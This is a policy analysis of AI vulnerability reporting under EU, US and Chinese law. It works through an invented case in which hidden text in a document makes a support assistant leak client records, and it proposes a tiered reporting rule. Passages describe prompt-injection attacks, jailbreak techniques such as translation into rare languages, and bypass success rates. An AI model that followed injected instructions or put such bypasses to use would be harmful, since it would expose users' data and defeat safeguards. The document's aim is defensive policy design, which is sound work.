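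In July, the European Commission published guidance on which software the Cyber Resilience Act covers. According to the summary in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software that runs elsewhere and that users only access. A phone app is a product, but a web application that people open only in a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a product.

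Applied to AI, the guidance appears to give these results:

| How customers get the model | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| Only through a browser | No |
| Through the developer's own desktop or phone app | Yes; the developer's servers probably count as the app's remote data processing |
| Inside another company's app or device | The app or device is covered and its maker is responsible; a model service designed outside that maker's responsibility probably is not |
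| As a download that customers run themselves | Yes, if the developer supplies it commercially; free open-source models that nobody monetises are outside |

The same attack on the same servers can therefore be reportable or not depending on whether the developer also offers an app. This is hard to justify from a customer's point of view, because the records are equally exposed. The distinction exists because the Act originated as a law about products. Its drafters did consider AI, since the preamble mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks as AI-specific vulnerabilities.

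According to Addleshaw Goddard, a maker that builds on someone else's component must report an exploited vulnerability in that component only if attackers have exploited it in the maker's own product. If they used the hidden text only against a rival's app, the maker would not have to report it but could do so voluntarily.

Hosted services outside the Act still have reporting duties. The Act's preamble refers cloud services to the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers medium-sized and large providers. According to Mondaq, NIS2's main reporting rule requires notice within 24 hours of any incident with a "significant impact" on the service, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a report to the regulator within 72 hours of a breach of personal data. Both rules apply only after an incident, so they don't help the 30 businesses on day 12.

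More of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect on 11 December 2027, including two duties that apply even if no attack has occurred. One will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the connector's fault lay in an open-source library, the developer would have to tell the library's maintainers but not the second developer, a competitor that supplies no part of the product.

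Manufacturers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities once an update is available. If the security risks of publishing outweigh the benefits, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This would end silent fixes for covered products, but not for an assistant available only in a browser.

### What a report contains and who sees it next

None of these laws requires the developer to send its model's weights, its training data or the attack text in a first report.

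| Law | Contents | Trade secrets | Public-records requests | Who may receive it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The product, the general nature of the weakness and attack, and protective measures; later the severity, impact and any known attacker | Authorities must protect them, subject to the Trade Secrets Directive's exceptions | No blanket exemption; access rules protect commercial interests and security | CSIRTs in other countries where the product is sold, and market surveillance authorities |
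| AI Act | The incident, the model's part in it and possible corrective measures | Much the same protection | Much the same position | National authorities and the Commission |
| SB 53 | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use of a model | Agencies must consider the risk before they share a report | Exempt | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
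| RAISE Act | The same items as in California | State records law protects them | State records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets | Partly a matter for the department, which has broad powers to write rules |
| China's 2021 rule | Product, version, technical features, possible harm and extent | Officials have a general duty to keep them secret | Trade secrets are generally exempt | The police ministry's warning centre and the national incident response team |

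California's form is very short. Counsel Stack reproduces the statute's list, and IRMI gives an identical list for New York. A developer could fill in either form without revealing anything a rival would want. Members of the public can use the same channels, so the researcher could report a critical safety incident that the developer had ignored, but not a vulnerability alone.

The exemption in California Legislature's *SB 53* nevertheless protects more than trade secrets. It covers the whole report, including the date and the reasons the event counted as an incident. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names, which will show how many incidents there were but not which product to be careful with. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the limits on sharing reports as a direction to be mindful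 of trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. That leaves the state free to pass a report to the federal government, which may handle it under different rules.

The European system is designed to share notifications more widely. A manufacturer submits one notification to its national CSIRT through a single platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the CSIRT then passes it without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. If the product is sold across the EU, 27 national teams receive the notification. At the 1% chance of a leak per recipient used earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%. A leak would do less damage than in the earlier comparisons, because at least one attacker already has the method.

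The national CSIRT can delay passing a notification on, but only in narrow circumstances. Under European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, and a label such as TLP:AMBER must not be enough to control them. One of these conditions must also apply:

- the manufacturer expects to have an effective mitigation within 72 hours
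- the notification contains enough information for someone to build an attack from it
- the CSIRT can give the others enough information to protect people without the full notification
- the CSIRT is acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to release the details

It can also withhold a notification from a national team that has been hacked or is badly run, and from everyone if the platform has been compromised. These powers sensibly address the industry's worry about leaks. For most AI vulnerabilities, the developer can make the second condition irrelevant by describing the attack without attaching the text.

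Under the regulation, user guidance can count as a mitigation. In the invented case, an instruction to switch the connector off might therefore end a delay based on the second or third condition. The regulation sets no standard for how well a measure has to work to count as "effective", so it's unclear whether a filter that stops most but not all attacks would qualify.

Until December 2027, only the reporting article and a chapter on certification bodies apply. Read literally, this timetable is flawed, because manufacturers must already report but the articles on confidentiality, voluntary reports and protection from extra liability for reporting take effect 15 months later. The fines, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, also start then. Authorities have other duties of secrecy in the meantime, but a cautious developer should mark its trade secrets and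 say how sensitive each part is, as the 72-hour notice allows.

### China's rule and the fear of government misuse

China's reporting rule is the best example for technology companies that argue governments will misuse vulnerability reports. The rule came into force on 1 September 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists it as still in force. According to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), the duties begin when a supplier discovers a vulnerability or learns of one from someone else. The supplier then has two days to report it to MIIT, whether or not a patch exists.

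The rule also generally bars finders from publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed, and they may not give unpublished vulnerabilities to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. A researcher in China could therefore send the hidden text to both developers but not to CERT/CC. Garrigues adds that publishing during important national events requires government approval, and that suppliers can be fined up to 500,000 yuan for failing to fix or report a vulnerability.

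Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced routes for the reports from the ministry's database to organisations connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. According to B2B Cyber Security, they warned that China controls several hacker groups and could use the information for attacks immediately. The researchers also suspected that the database was the source of a steady supply of new "zero-days", flaws that attackers use before the supplier has a fix. In 2022, Microsoft had similarly inferred a link between a rise in the use of zero-days by groups based in China and the rule's first full year.

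This is good evidence that intelligence services can get the reports and weaker evidence that they use them. Neither organisation publicly traced a particular vulnerability from a supplier's report to an attack. Chinese groups might have used more zero-days anyway, by hiring better researchers or buying more flaws. But outsiders would struggle to obtain proof, and a company deciding whether to report can reasonably act on the suspicion. All the evidence concerns ordinary software, not AI models.

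How far the fear applies to other laws depends on what a government receives and who sees it. China's ministry gets technical details of flaws that attackers may not know about, the kind most valuable to a spy. A CSIRT in the EU gets a general description of a flaw that someone is already exploiting. An intelligence service could still use that description against targets that have not protected themselves, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not explicitly ban passing notifications to such a service. The Chinese evidence therefore supports limits on what a report contains and who may use it. It does not show that every duty to report is dangerous, and it has very little bearing on California's four-line form.

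The Accord also warned that other countries would copy any reporting rule. China did not need a European example, since its rule came three years before the Cyber Resilience Act became law.

### The invented case under each law

Suppose the developer sells its assistant in the EU, the US and China, and its model is large enough for all the AI laws to apply. Some customers use the assistant in a browser and others in a desktop app. In the first version of this example, nobody ever finds an attack. In the second, a business in Ireland discovers on day 20 that a stranger has used the hidden text to take the records of 2,000 clients, and the developer confirms it the same day.

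| Law | No known attack | One attack confirmed on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, browser only | No duty | No duty under this Act |
| Cyber Resilience Act, with the desktop app | No duty | Early warning by day 21, fuller notice by day 23, final report by day 26; warn affected users |
| NIS2 and GDPR | No duty to report an incident | NIS2 notice by day 21 if the impact is significant; the Irish business reports the data breach by day 23 |
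| AI Act | No duty | If the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report to the AI Office by day 25 under the code |
| SB 53 | No duty | No duty |
| RAISE Act | No duty | No duty, even after it takes effect |
| China's 2021 rule | Report by day 2 | The day 2 report should already have gone in |

In the first version, the developer has to notify only China, but the deadline is short. The researcher's email arrives on day 0, so the two days could run out before the developer confirms the weakness on day 5. The rule also covers vulnerabilities that a supplier learns of from others, although a developer might argue that it has not "discovered" anything until day 5 and report on day 7. It is less clear whether the rule covers a hosted assistant. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes the two-day report as a duty of vendors, whereas Chambers'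 *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) applies it to network operators, a term that would fit a company running a service on its own machines. The developer should get Chinese legal advice before it enters the market rather than after a report arrives.

If a company sells in China and follows the rule, a foreign ministry learns about the weakness ten days before the 30 businesses do. That makes it hard for the company to argue that the information is too sensitive to share with those businesses.

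In the second version, the Cyber Resilience Act helps customers the most. Once the developer knows of the attack, it must tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the attack and any steps they can take. If it doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may tell them itself. This duty overlaps with the private notice of day 12, which the developer would need to update to say that an attack had happened.

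The Act's deadline for the final report suits partial fixes poorly. The report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. On a strict reading, the filter available on day 12 makes the report due on day 26, seven weeks before the redesign on day 75. The CSIRT can and should ask for status updates in between. A developer that wants to be useful would send its report on time, label the filter as partial and send a supplement on day 75.

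The duty to report is least certain under the AI Act. Stealing client records breaches data protection, a fundamental right in the EU, and the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches among its incidents. But one theft from one business may not count as "serious". With little extra work, the developer could send the AI Office the same facts it gave the CSIRT and let the office decide.

The California and New York laws would not require a report, because the theft of 2,000 records falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither law would normally apply even if attackers stole the records of all 30 businesses. Separate state data breach laws could require notice to the people affected, but only after the theft.

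Keeping a single factual record makes these reports manageable. The version the developer wrote for the authority on day 12 already contains nearly everything the 72-hour notice needs. On day 20, the developer would have to add the date of the attack, the number of records and any information about who the attacker was. Addleshaw Goddard recommends aligning the different procedures so that one event doesn't produce inconsistent notifications. The developer also has to know which deadline applies, because an engineer who finds a suspicious log entry on a Friday evening may have until Saturday evening to send the early warning.

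## Writing a risk-based reporting rule

Outside China, no law in force would make the developer report its vulnerability before someone exploits it. A new rule could close that gap by requiring early reports of the most dangerous vulnerabilities and only total counts of minor ones. Companies often ask for "risk-based" rules of this kind but don't say who should measure the risk or how.

### What the NIST filings asked for

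In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). AI agents are systems that use a model to take actions, as the support assistant does. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that the center received more than 80 substantive comments and that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new regime.

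Trade associations wanted voluntary, risk-based guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, asked the government to define safety outcomes and let industry choose the methods. It warned that mandatory public disclosures could give attackers a roadmap. TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, wanted expectations to rise with an agent's autonomy, privileges and the damage it could do. It cited aviation, where regulators replaced uniform waivers with rules that depend on the risk of the operation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) also supported voluntary guidelines but called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" and asked for repeatable ways to measure resistance to it.

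The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, took the opposite view. Writing on its behalf in *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argued that voluntary reporting fails because companies have reasons not to disclose and no single company can see the overall pattern. He proposed requiring companies above a certain size or capability to file short incident reports, and creating a body like CERT/CC for agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked for a standard format that would also record near misses, such as attacks that a safeguard blocked.

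Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a shared database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on the CVE list. Such a database could cover weaknesses in hosted products, which often get no CVE number, but entries should appear only after the weakness is fixed. Anthropic and Microsoft asked for new definitions, because existing US ones do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions.

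*AI Incident Management*, by NIST staff (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. The theft of client records would belong in the first category, and using a bypass to help make a biological weapon would belong in the second. The first category also includes events that "imminently" endanger a system. A weakness known only to a friendly researcher probably does not, so a rule on vulnerabilities needs its own trigger.

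Companies can face pressure to follow even voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a test of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it. But a court considers reasonable care only after someone has suffered harm and sued. The rule below therefore requires early reports of serious vulnerabilities and calls for little information about the rest.

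### Scope and trigger

The rule covers AI vulnerabilities in products that a company supplies commercially, whatever the size of the model. In the invented case, the danger comes from the connector and the client records, and a small model could leak those records as easily as a large one. A narrower rule that applied only to the largest models, as California's does, would spare small firms but could miss such a leak. The rule can excuse small companies from reporting routine statistics while still requiring them to report serious weaknesses.

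The rule does not cover biased answers, invented facts and other faults that occur without an attacker. In comments on another NIST document, summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Hacking Policy Council points out that companies find, check and disclose these faults differently from security vulnerabilities. The faults need a separate procedure, even though some are just as dangerous.

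BSA (2024), in comments on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, argued that developers often cannot see how customers use their models. Contracts may stop developers from looking at customer data, and deployers are usually better placed to notice misuse. That is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for detecting every attack, but it doesn't excuse a developer that has already received a finder's report. The duty to report should fall on the company that confirms the vulnerability, and a deployer that notices an attack should have to tell the developer.

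The reporting duty could start when a report arrives, when the company confirms it, when an attacker uses the weakness or when somebody suffers harm. Starting on arrival would be fastest but send the authorities many false alarms. Waiting for an attack keeps the number of reports down, but the first victim gets no warning. Confirmation is the best compromise, provided that a company cannot delay it by testing slowly, so the rule treats a report as confirmed after ten days unless the company has shown that the report is wrong. In the invented case, the developer reproduces the attack on day 5 and the deadlines run from then.

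### What software severity scores miss

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's help, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anyone can check how a score was calculated, and two companies can compare their results.

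CVSS does not account for an attack's success rate. Under version 3.1, a reasonable score for the hidden text is 6.5, because the attack works remotely, is easy, needs no account, exposes confidential data and requires someone to open a document. The filter cuts the success rate from 60% to 8%, but the base score stays at 6.5. An optional adjustment for a temporary fix lowers the score to 6.3, but it would do the same for a filter that stopped only one attack in ten. A bypass that helps someone make a pathogen does not damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any computer system, so on a strict reading it scores 0.

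Researchers have found other gaps in CVSS. Version 3.1 has no direct way to describe an attack that runs up a customer's bill or traps an agent in a loop, according to *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026). *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that an insider threat gets the same score whether a company runs a model on its own machines or on someone else's. *SkillVetBench* (2026) compared CVSS scores with an AI judge's assessments of agent add-ons. Add-ons in the data exposure category averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, although the judge considered them suspicious. The AI judge can be wrong too, but 1.84 seems too low for a weakness that leaks client records.

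CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is meant to help organisations decide which software flaws to patch first, by listing those that attackers are already using. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy. The invented weakness has none of these on day 5. A flaw's presence on such a list is good evidence that the danger is real, but its absence proves very little when the flaw is in a hosted AI product.

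### A score and four tiers

The rule needs a measure that takes account of severity, reach, success rate, ease of use and the protection already in place. Severity comes first, and the company judges it by the worst thing the attack can realistically do:

- 1 if it breaks a content policy without causing real loss
- 3 if it can take confidential data, money or control of an account
- 10 if it can cause deaths or give serious help with mass harm

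An attack success rate alone would miss some of this. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the worst action that AI agents took under attack. It found that one defence with a reported attack success rate of zero still let an agent take an action outside its proper scope.

The company then gives the vulnerability 0 to 3 points on each of the other factors:

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
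| Reach | Only the attacker's own account | Up to 10,000 people | Up to 1 million people | More than 1 million |
| Chance of success in ten attempts | Under 5% | 5% to 30% | 30% to 80% | Over 80% |
| Ease of use | Needs inside access | A specialist needs days | A skilled person needs hours | Anyone with the text can do it |
| Protection in place | Complete | Most customers at risk have stopped the attack | Partial | None |

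The score is severity × (reach + success + ease + protection). Multiplying by severity keeps a harmless trick from reaching a high tier just because it is easy and reliable.

| Tier | Score | First report to the coordinator | Notice to customers who can act | Updates until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 15 | Quarterly total only | None | None |
| Medium | 15 to 29 | 14 days | 14 days | Every 30 days |
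| High | 30 to 59 | 7 days | 7 days | Every 14 days |
| Critical | 60 or more | 24 hours | 72 hours | Every 7 days |

A vulnerability's first score sets the reporting deadline. Otherwise a company could wait for a partial fix, score the vulnerability again and give itself another week. Later scores change only how often the company has to send updates.

A reporting rule needs a single definition of a successful bypass. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of bypass on three small open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English. The models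 are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but the measurement problem would be the same with newer models.

The number of attempts matters too. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 without any bypass. Under the stricter test, none succeeded with one attempt each, but half did with 100.

The rule fixes the number of attempts at ten and requires the company to publish how it decides whether an attempt succeeded. To allow for small samples, the company uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, which is the range of true rates that fit the results.

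All these weights are judgements, because no experiment can show that data theft deserves a 3 or that ten attempts is the right number. The severity values express urgency, not the amount of harm. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on language models, also compares how stable attacks are and how well they transfer to other models. The rule deals with transfer by requiring notice to other developers. The government should publish its weights, test them on past cases and revise them when they give absurd results.

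### Three cases with numbers

In a **minor policy bypass**, a role-play prompt makes the assistant write rude limericks in nine attempts out of ten. Anyone can use the prompt and nothing blocks it, but it affects only the person who types it. The score is 1 × (0 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 9, so the developer adds one to a quarterly total. A vulnerability of severity 1 can score at most 12, which is still in the low tier.

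Suppose each of the 30 businesses in the invented case holds records on 2,000 clients, which puts 60,000 people at risk. Before the filter, ten attempts are almost certain to succeed. The score is 3 × (2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 33, which is high, and both the first report and the notice to customers are due on day 12.

After the filter, 16 of 200 tests succeed. The measured rate is 8%, but the true rate could be as high as 12.6%, which would give a 74% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The score falls to 3 × (2 + 2 + 3 + 2) = 27, which is in the medium tier. Without the severity multiplier, the weakness would now tie with the limericks at nine points each.

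With the smaller test mentioned earlier (two successes in 25 attempts), the chance of success in ten attempts could be as high as 94%. The score would be 30 and the case would stay in the high tier, which gives a company a reason to test its filter thoroughly.

Once 24 businesses switch the connector off, the score is 3 × (2 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 24. The weights matter a good deal. If data theft had a severity of 2 instead of 3, the original score would be 22 and the businesses might not get their warning until day 19.

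**A bypass that gives serious help with mass harm.** A specialist gets a model to give detailed help with a biological weapon in 10 of 200 attempts. The true success rate could be 9%, which would mean a 61% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Anyone could be a victim, and no protection is in place. The score is 10 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 3) = 90, so the developer has 24 hours to report.

Suppose a filter then cuts the success rate to 0.3%. The score falls to 10 × (3 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 60, which is barely in the critical tier. A company that scored reach one point lower would get 50 and fall below the tier. But someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. A score is a poor way to decide cases like this, so the rule needs some triggers that override it.

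### What the report contains and who receives it

The first report should be short enough to write while engineers are still working on the problem. The form that Longpre and colleagues built has up to 30 fields but requires only six. A supplier can reasonably give a little more than a volunteer:

- the product, its version and how customers reach it
- what the attack can do, and to how many people
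- the success rate and the number of tests
- the protection in place and the expected date of a full fix
- any evidence of real attacks, and the dates the logs cover
- other products or developers that may have the same weakness
- whether the finder has published or plans to

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer on the first day. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that the last item was critical for deciding what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on their forms.

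The choice of recipient and the legal protections have to work together, because companies will tell a coordinator more if they know what can happen to the report.

| Provision | The rule | Best case for a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One national coordinator, independent of the companies and of intelligence agencies | A government agency may have more money and more power to act |
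| Government use | Only to warn and protect people and to enforce this rule | Police or intelligence officers might use a report to stop an attacker |
| Trade secrets | The company marks them, and anyone who receives them must keep them secret | Outside experts could check the cause sooner |
| Public records | Reports are exempt; a closing report is public | Journalists could expose a slow company earlier |
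| Liability | Nobody can sue a company for making an honest report, but claims over the weakness itself remain | Full immunity might bring in more reports |
| Contracts | The duty overrides any confidentiality term, including a finder's NDA | Customers would keep more control over information about their systems |

BSA doubted that governments should receive these reports. It argued that a new reporting system would use scarce public money, that government computers might be less secure than a company's, and that reports of threats that never caused harm would have little use. The first two points are good reasons to keep reports short and use a single coordinator. The third is wrong in the invented case, because the 30 businesses can prevent the harm if they hear about the threat in time.

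A central store of unfixed weaknesses would still attract spies. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by keeping no copies of reports by default, but a coordinator that has to follow up on cases cannot do the same. It can instead leave the attack text with the developer and send someone to watch a demonstration. Once a vulnerability has a fix, the coordinator can delete the technical details and keep the dates.

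Protection from lawsuits should not extend to late or false reports, or the coordinator could not enforce the rule. Developers may also worry that sharing information with a rival will break competition law. In *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute called for an antitrust safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, and for the US competition authorities to add prompt-injection patterns to their 2014 statement on sharing threat information. The rule could include both measures, limited to technical facts and excluding prices and product plans.

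### Notice, delay and publication

The supplier should notify customers directly, because it knows who they are. It has to notify only customers who can act on the information. A contract may promise notice sooner than the rule requires, but not later. An ordinary business customer can do very little about the biological bypass, but other developers can, so the coordinator warns those developers instead.

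A company may have a good reason to delay a notice. Police might be about to arrest an attacker, or the notice, however vague, might reveal a weakness that customers cannot guard against. The rule allows a delay if the company tells the coordinator in writing whom a notice would harm, why a less detailed notice would not prevent that harm, and what event will end the need for secrecy. Each delay lasts seven days, and the coordinator can renew it twice. If the coordinator doesn't answer, the delay ends and the company must send the notice.

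The developer in the invented case would not qualify, because its customers have a switch and the notice can leave out the hidden text. On the assumptions used earlier, each week without a notice allows 6.4 more successful attacks if attackers do not know about the weakness, and 64 more if they do. The maximum delay of three weeks would therefore allow about 19 to 192 more successful attacks.

A general account becomes public when every affected developer has a fix or 90 days after the first report, whichever comes first. The deadline applies even if the problem is still open, because customers have more reason to know about a weakness that may never go away. *Agent Security RFI*, another of the NIST filings, says that weaknesses in agents are harder to reproduce reliably than software bugs and harder to confirm as resolved, which is an argument against any fixed date. The coordinator could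 extend the deadline by 30 days at a time, publicly and with reasons. If a bypass gives serious help with mass harm, the account omits the prompt for as long as it works on any widely available model.

### Reporting after the fact

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord suggests a milder alternative called "after-action reporting", in which governments could require a company to explain, after fixing a vulnerability, when it discovered, investigated and fixed it. This would let officials check for unreasonable delays without spreading details of an unpatched weakness or distracting the engineers working on it. For a software bug that a company patches within a few days, a later report would be nearly as good as an early one.

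A reporting duty that starts with a complete fix works badly when the fix is only partial. In the invented case, the earliest report would arrive on day 75. If attackers never rediscovered the weakness, nine weeks without notice would allow 72 successful attacks (9 × 8), compared with about 14 after a private notice (9 × 1.6). If no complete fix ever came, the duty would never apply.

The rule can still use the Accord's idea. If a complete fix reaches every customer before the first report is due, the company needs to report a medium or high vulnerability only after the fix. This rewards fast repairs and keeps many short-lived weaknesses out of the coordinator's files. The finder or the coordinator should confirm that the fix works, because the company would benefit from declaring it complete too early.

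All other medium, high and critical cases also end with a closing report. It is due 30 days after the fix, or on day 120 if there is no fix. It lists the dates, the scores, any delays and the reasons for them. In the invented case, it would be due on day 105, the same day as the attack text.

### Companies that grade their own risk

A company that scores its own vulnerabilities can avoid most of these duties by choosing lower numbers. Lowering the reach score by one point moved the biological bypass out of the critical tier. Mallah argues that self-assessment is not enough, and that people with no commercial interest in a system should identify its risks. Even BSA saw a problem with the draft US guidance letting developers define a misuse incident for themselves, because there would be no common baseline for comparing systems.

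An outside body could score everything instead, but it could become a bottleneck and would know less about the product. In the first days, only the developer may know how many customers use the connector. It is better to let the company score first and limit what it can gain from a low score.

**Fixed triggers.** Some facts decide the tier whatever the score:

- A vulnerability is critical if it can cause deaths or give serious help with mass harm.
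- It is also critical if an attacker has used it to take data, money or control of an account.
- A medium or high vulnerability moves up one tier if a second, unconnected finder reports it, or if logs show that someone has tried to use it and failed.

The last trigger uses the near misses that the Foundation for American Innovation wants companies to record. If the day-12 filter blocks a stranger's document containing the same hidden text, nobody has lost anything, but the developer now knows that the attack is no longer secret. As under the existing laws, a company with poor logs would have less to report, so the rule should require suppliers to keep the security logs that they can access for at least 90 days.

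The company records each score when it assigns it, along with the test results, the name of the person responsible and an explanation of one or two sentences. It can add to the entry later but cannot alter it. The finder sees the score and can appeal to the coordinator. This check takes little extra work because the finder already knows how the attack works. The dated record also helps a company that had honest reasons for a low score to show them.

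**Audit.** Each year an auditor chosen by the coordinator, not the company, tests a random sample of low-rated vulnerabilities. The sample can be small. If a company has wrongly rated 5% of a long list, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor should repeat some attacks instead of only reading the files. AI tools can help with the rest, though the AI judges in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* all had trouble recognizing attacks that become more serious over several steps.

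Honest mistakes should lead to a corrected score and perhaps a larger sample the next year. Fines are for late, false or missing reports, never for having a vulnerability, because a company that expects punishment for what it finds will search less thoroughly. Fines also have to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of hiding a weakness. If hiding one saves a company $500,000 and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, a fine below $5 million leaves the company better off on average.
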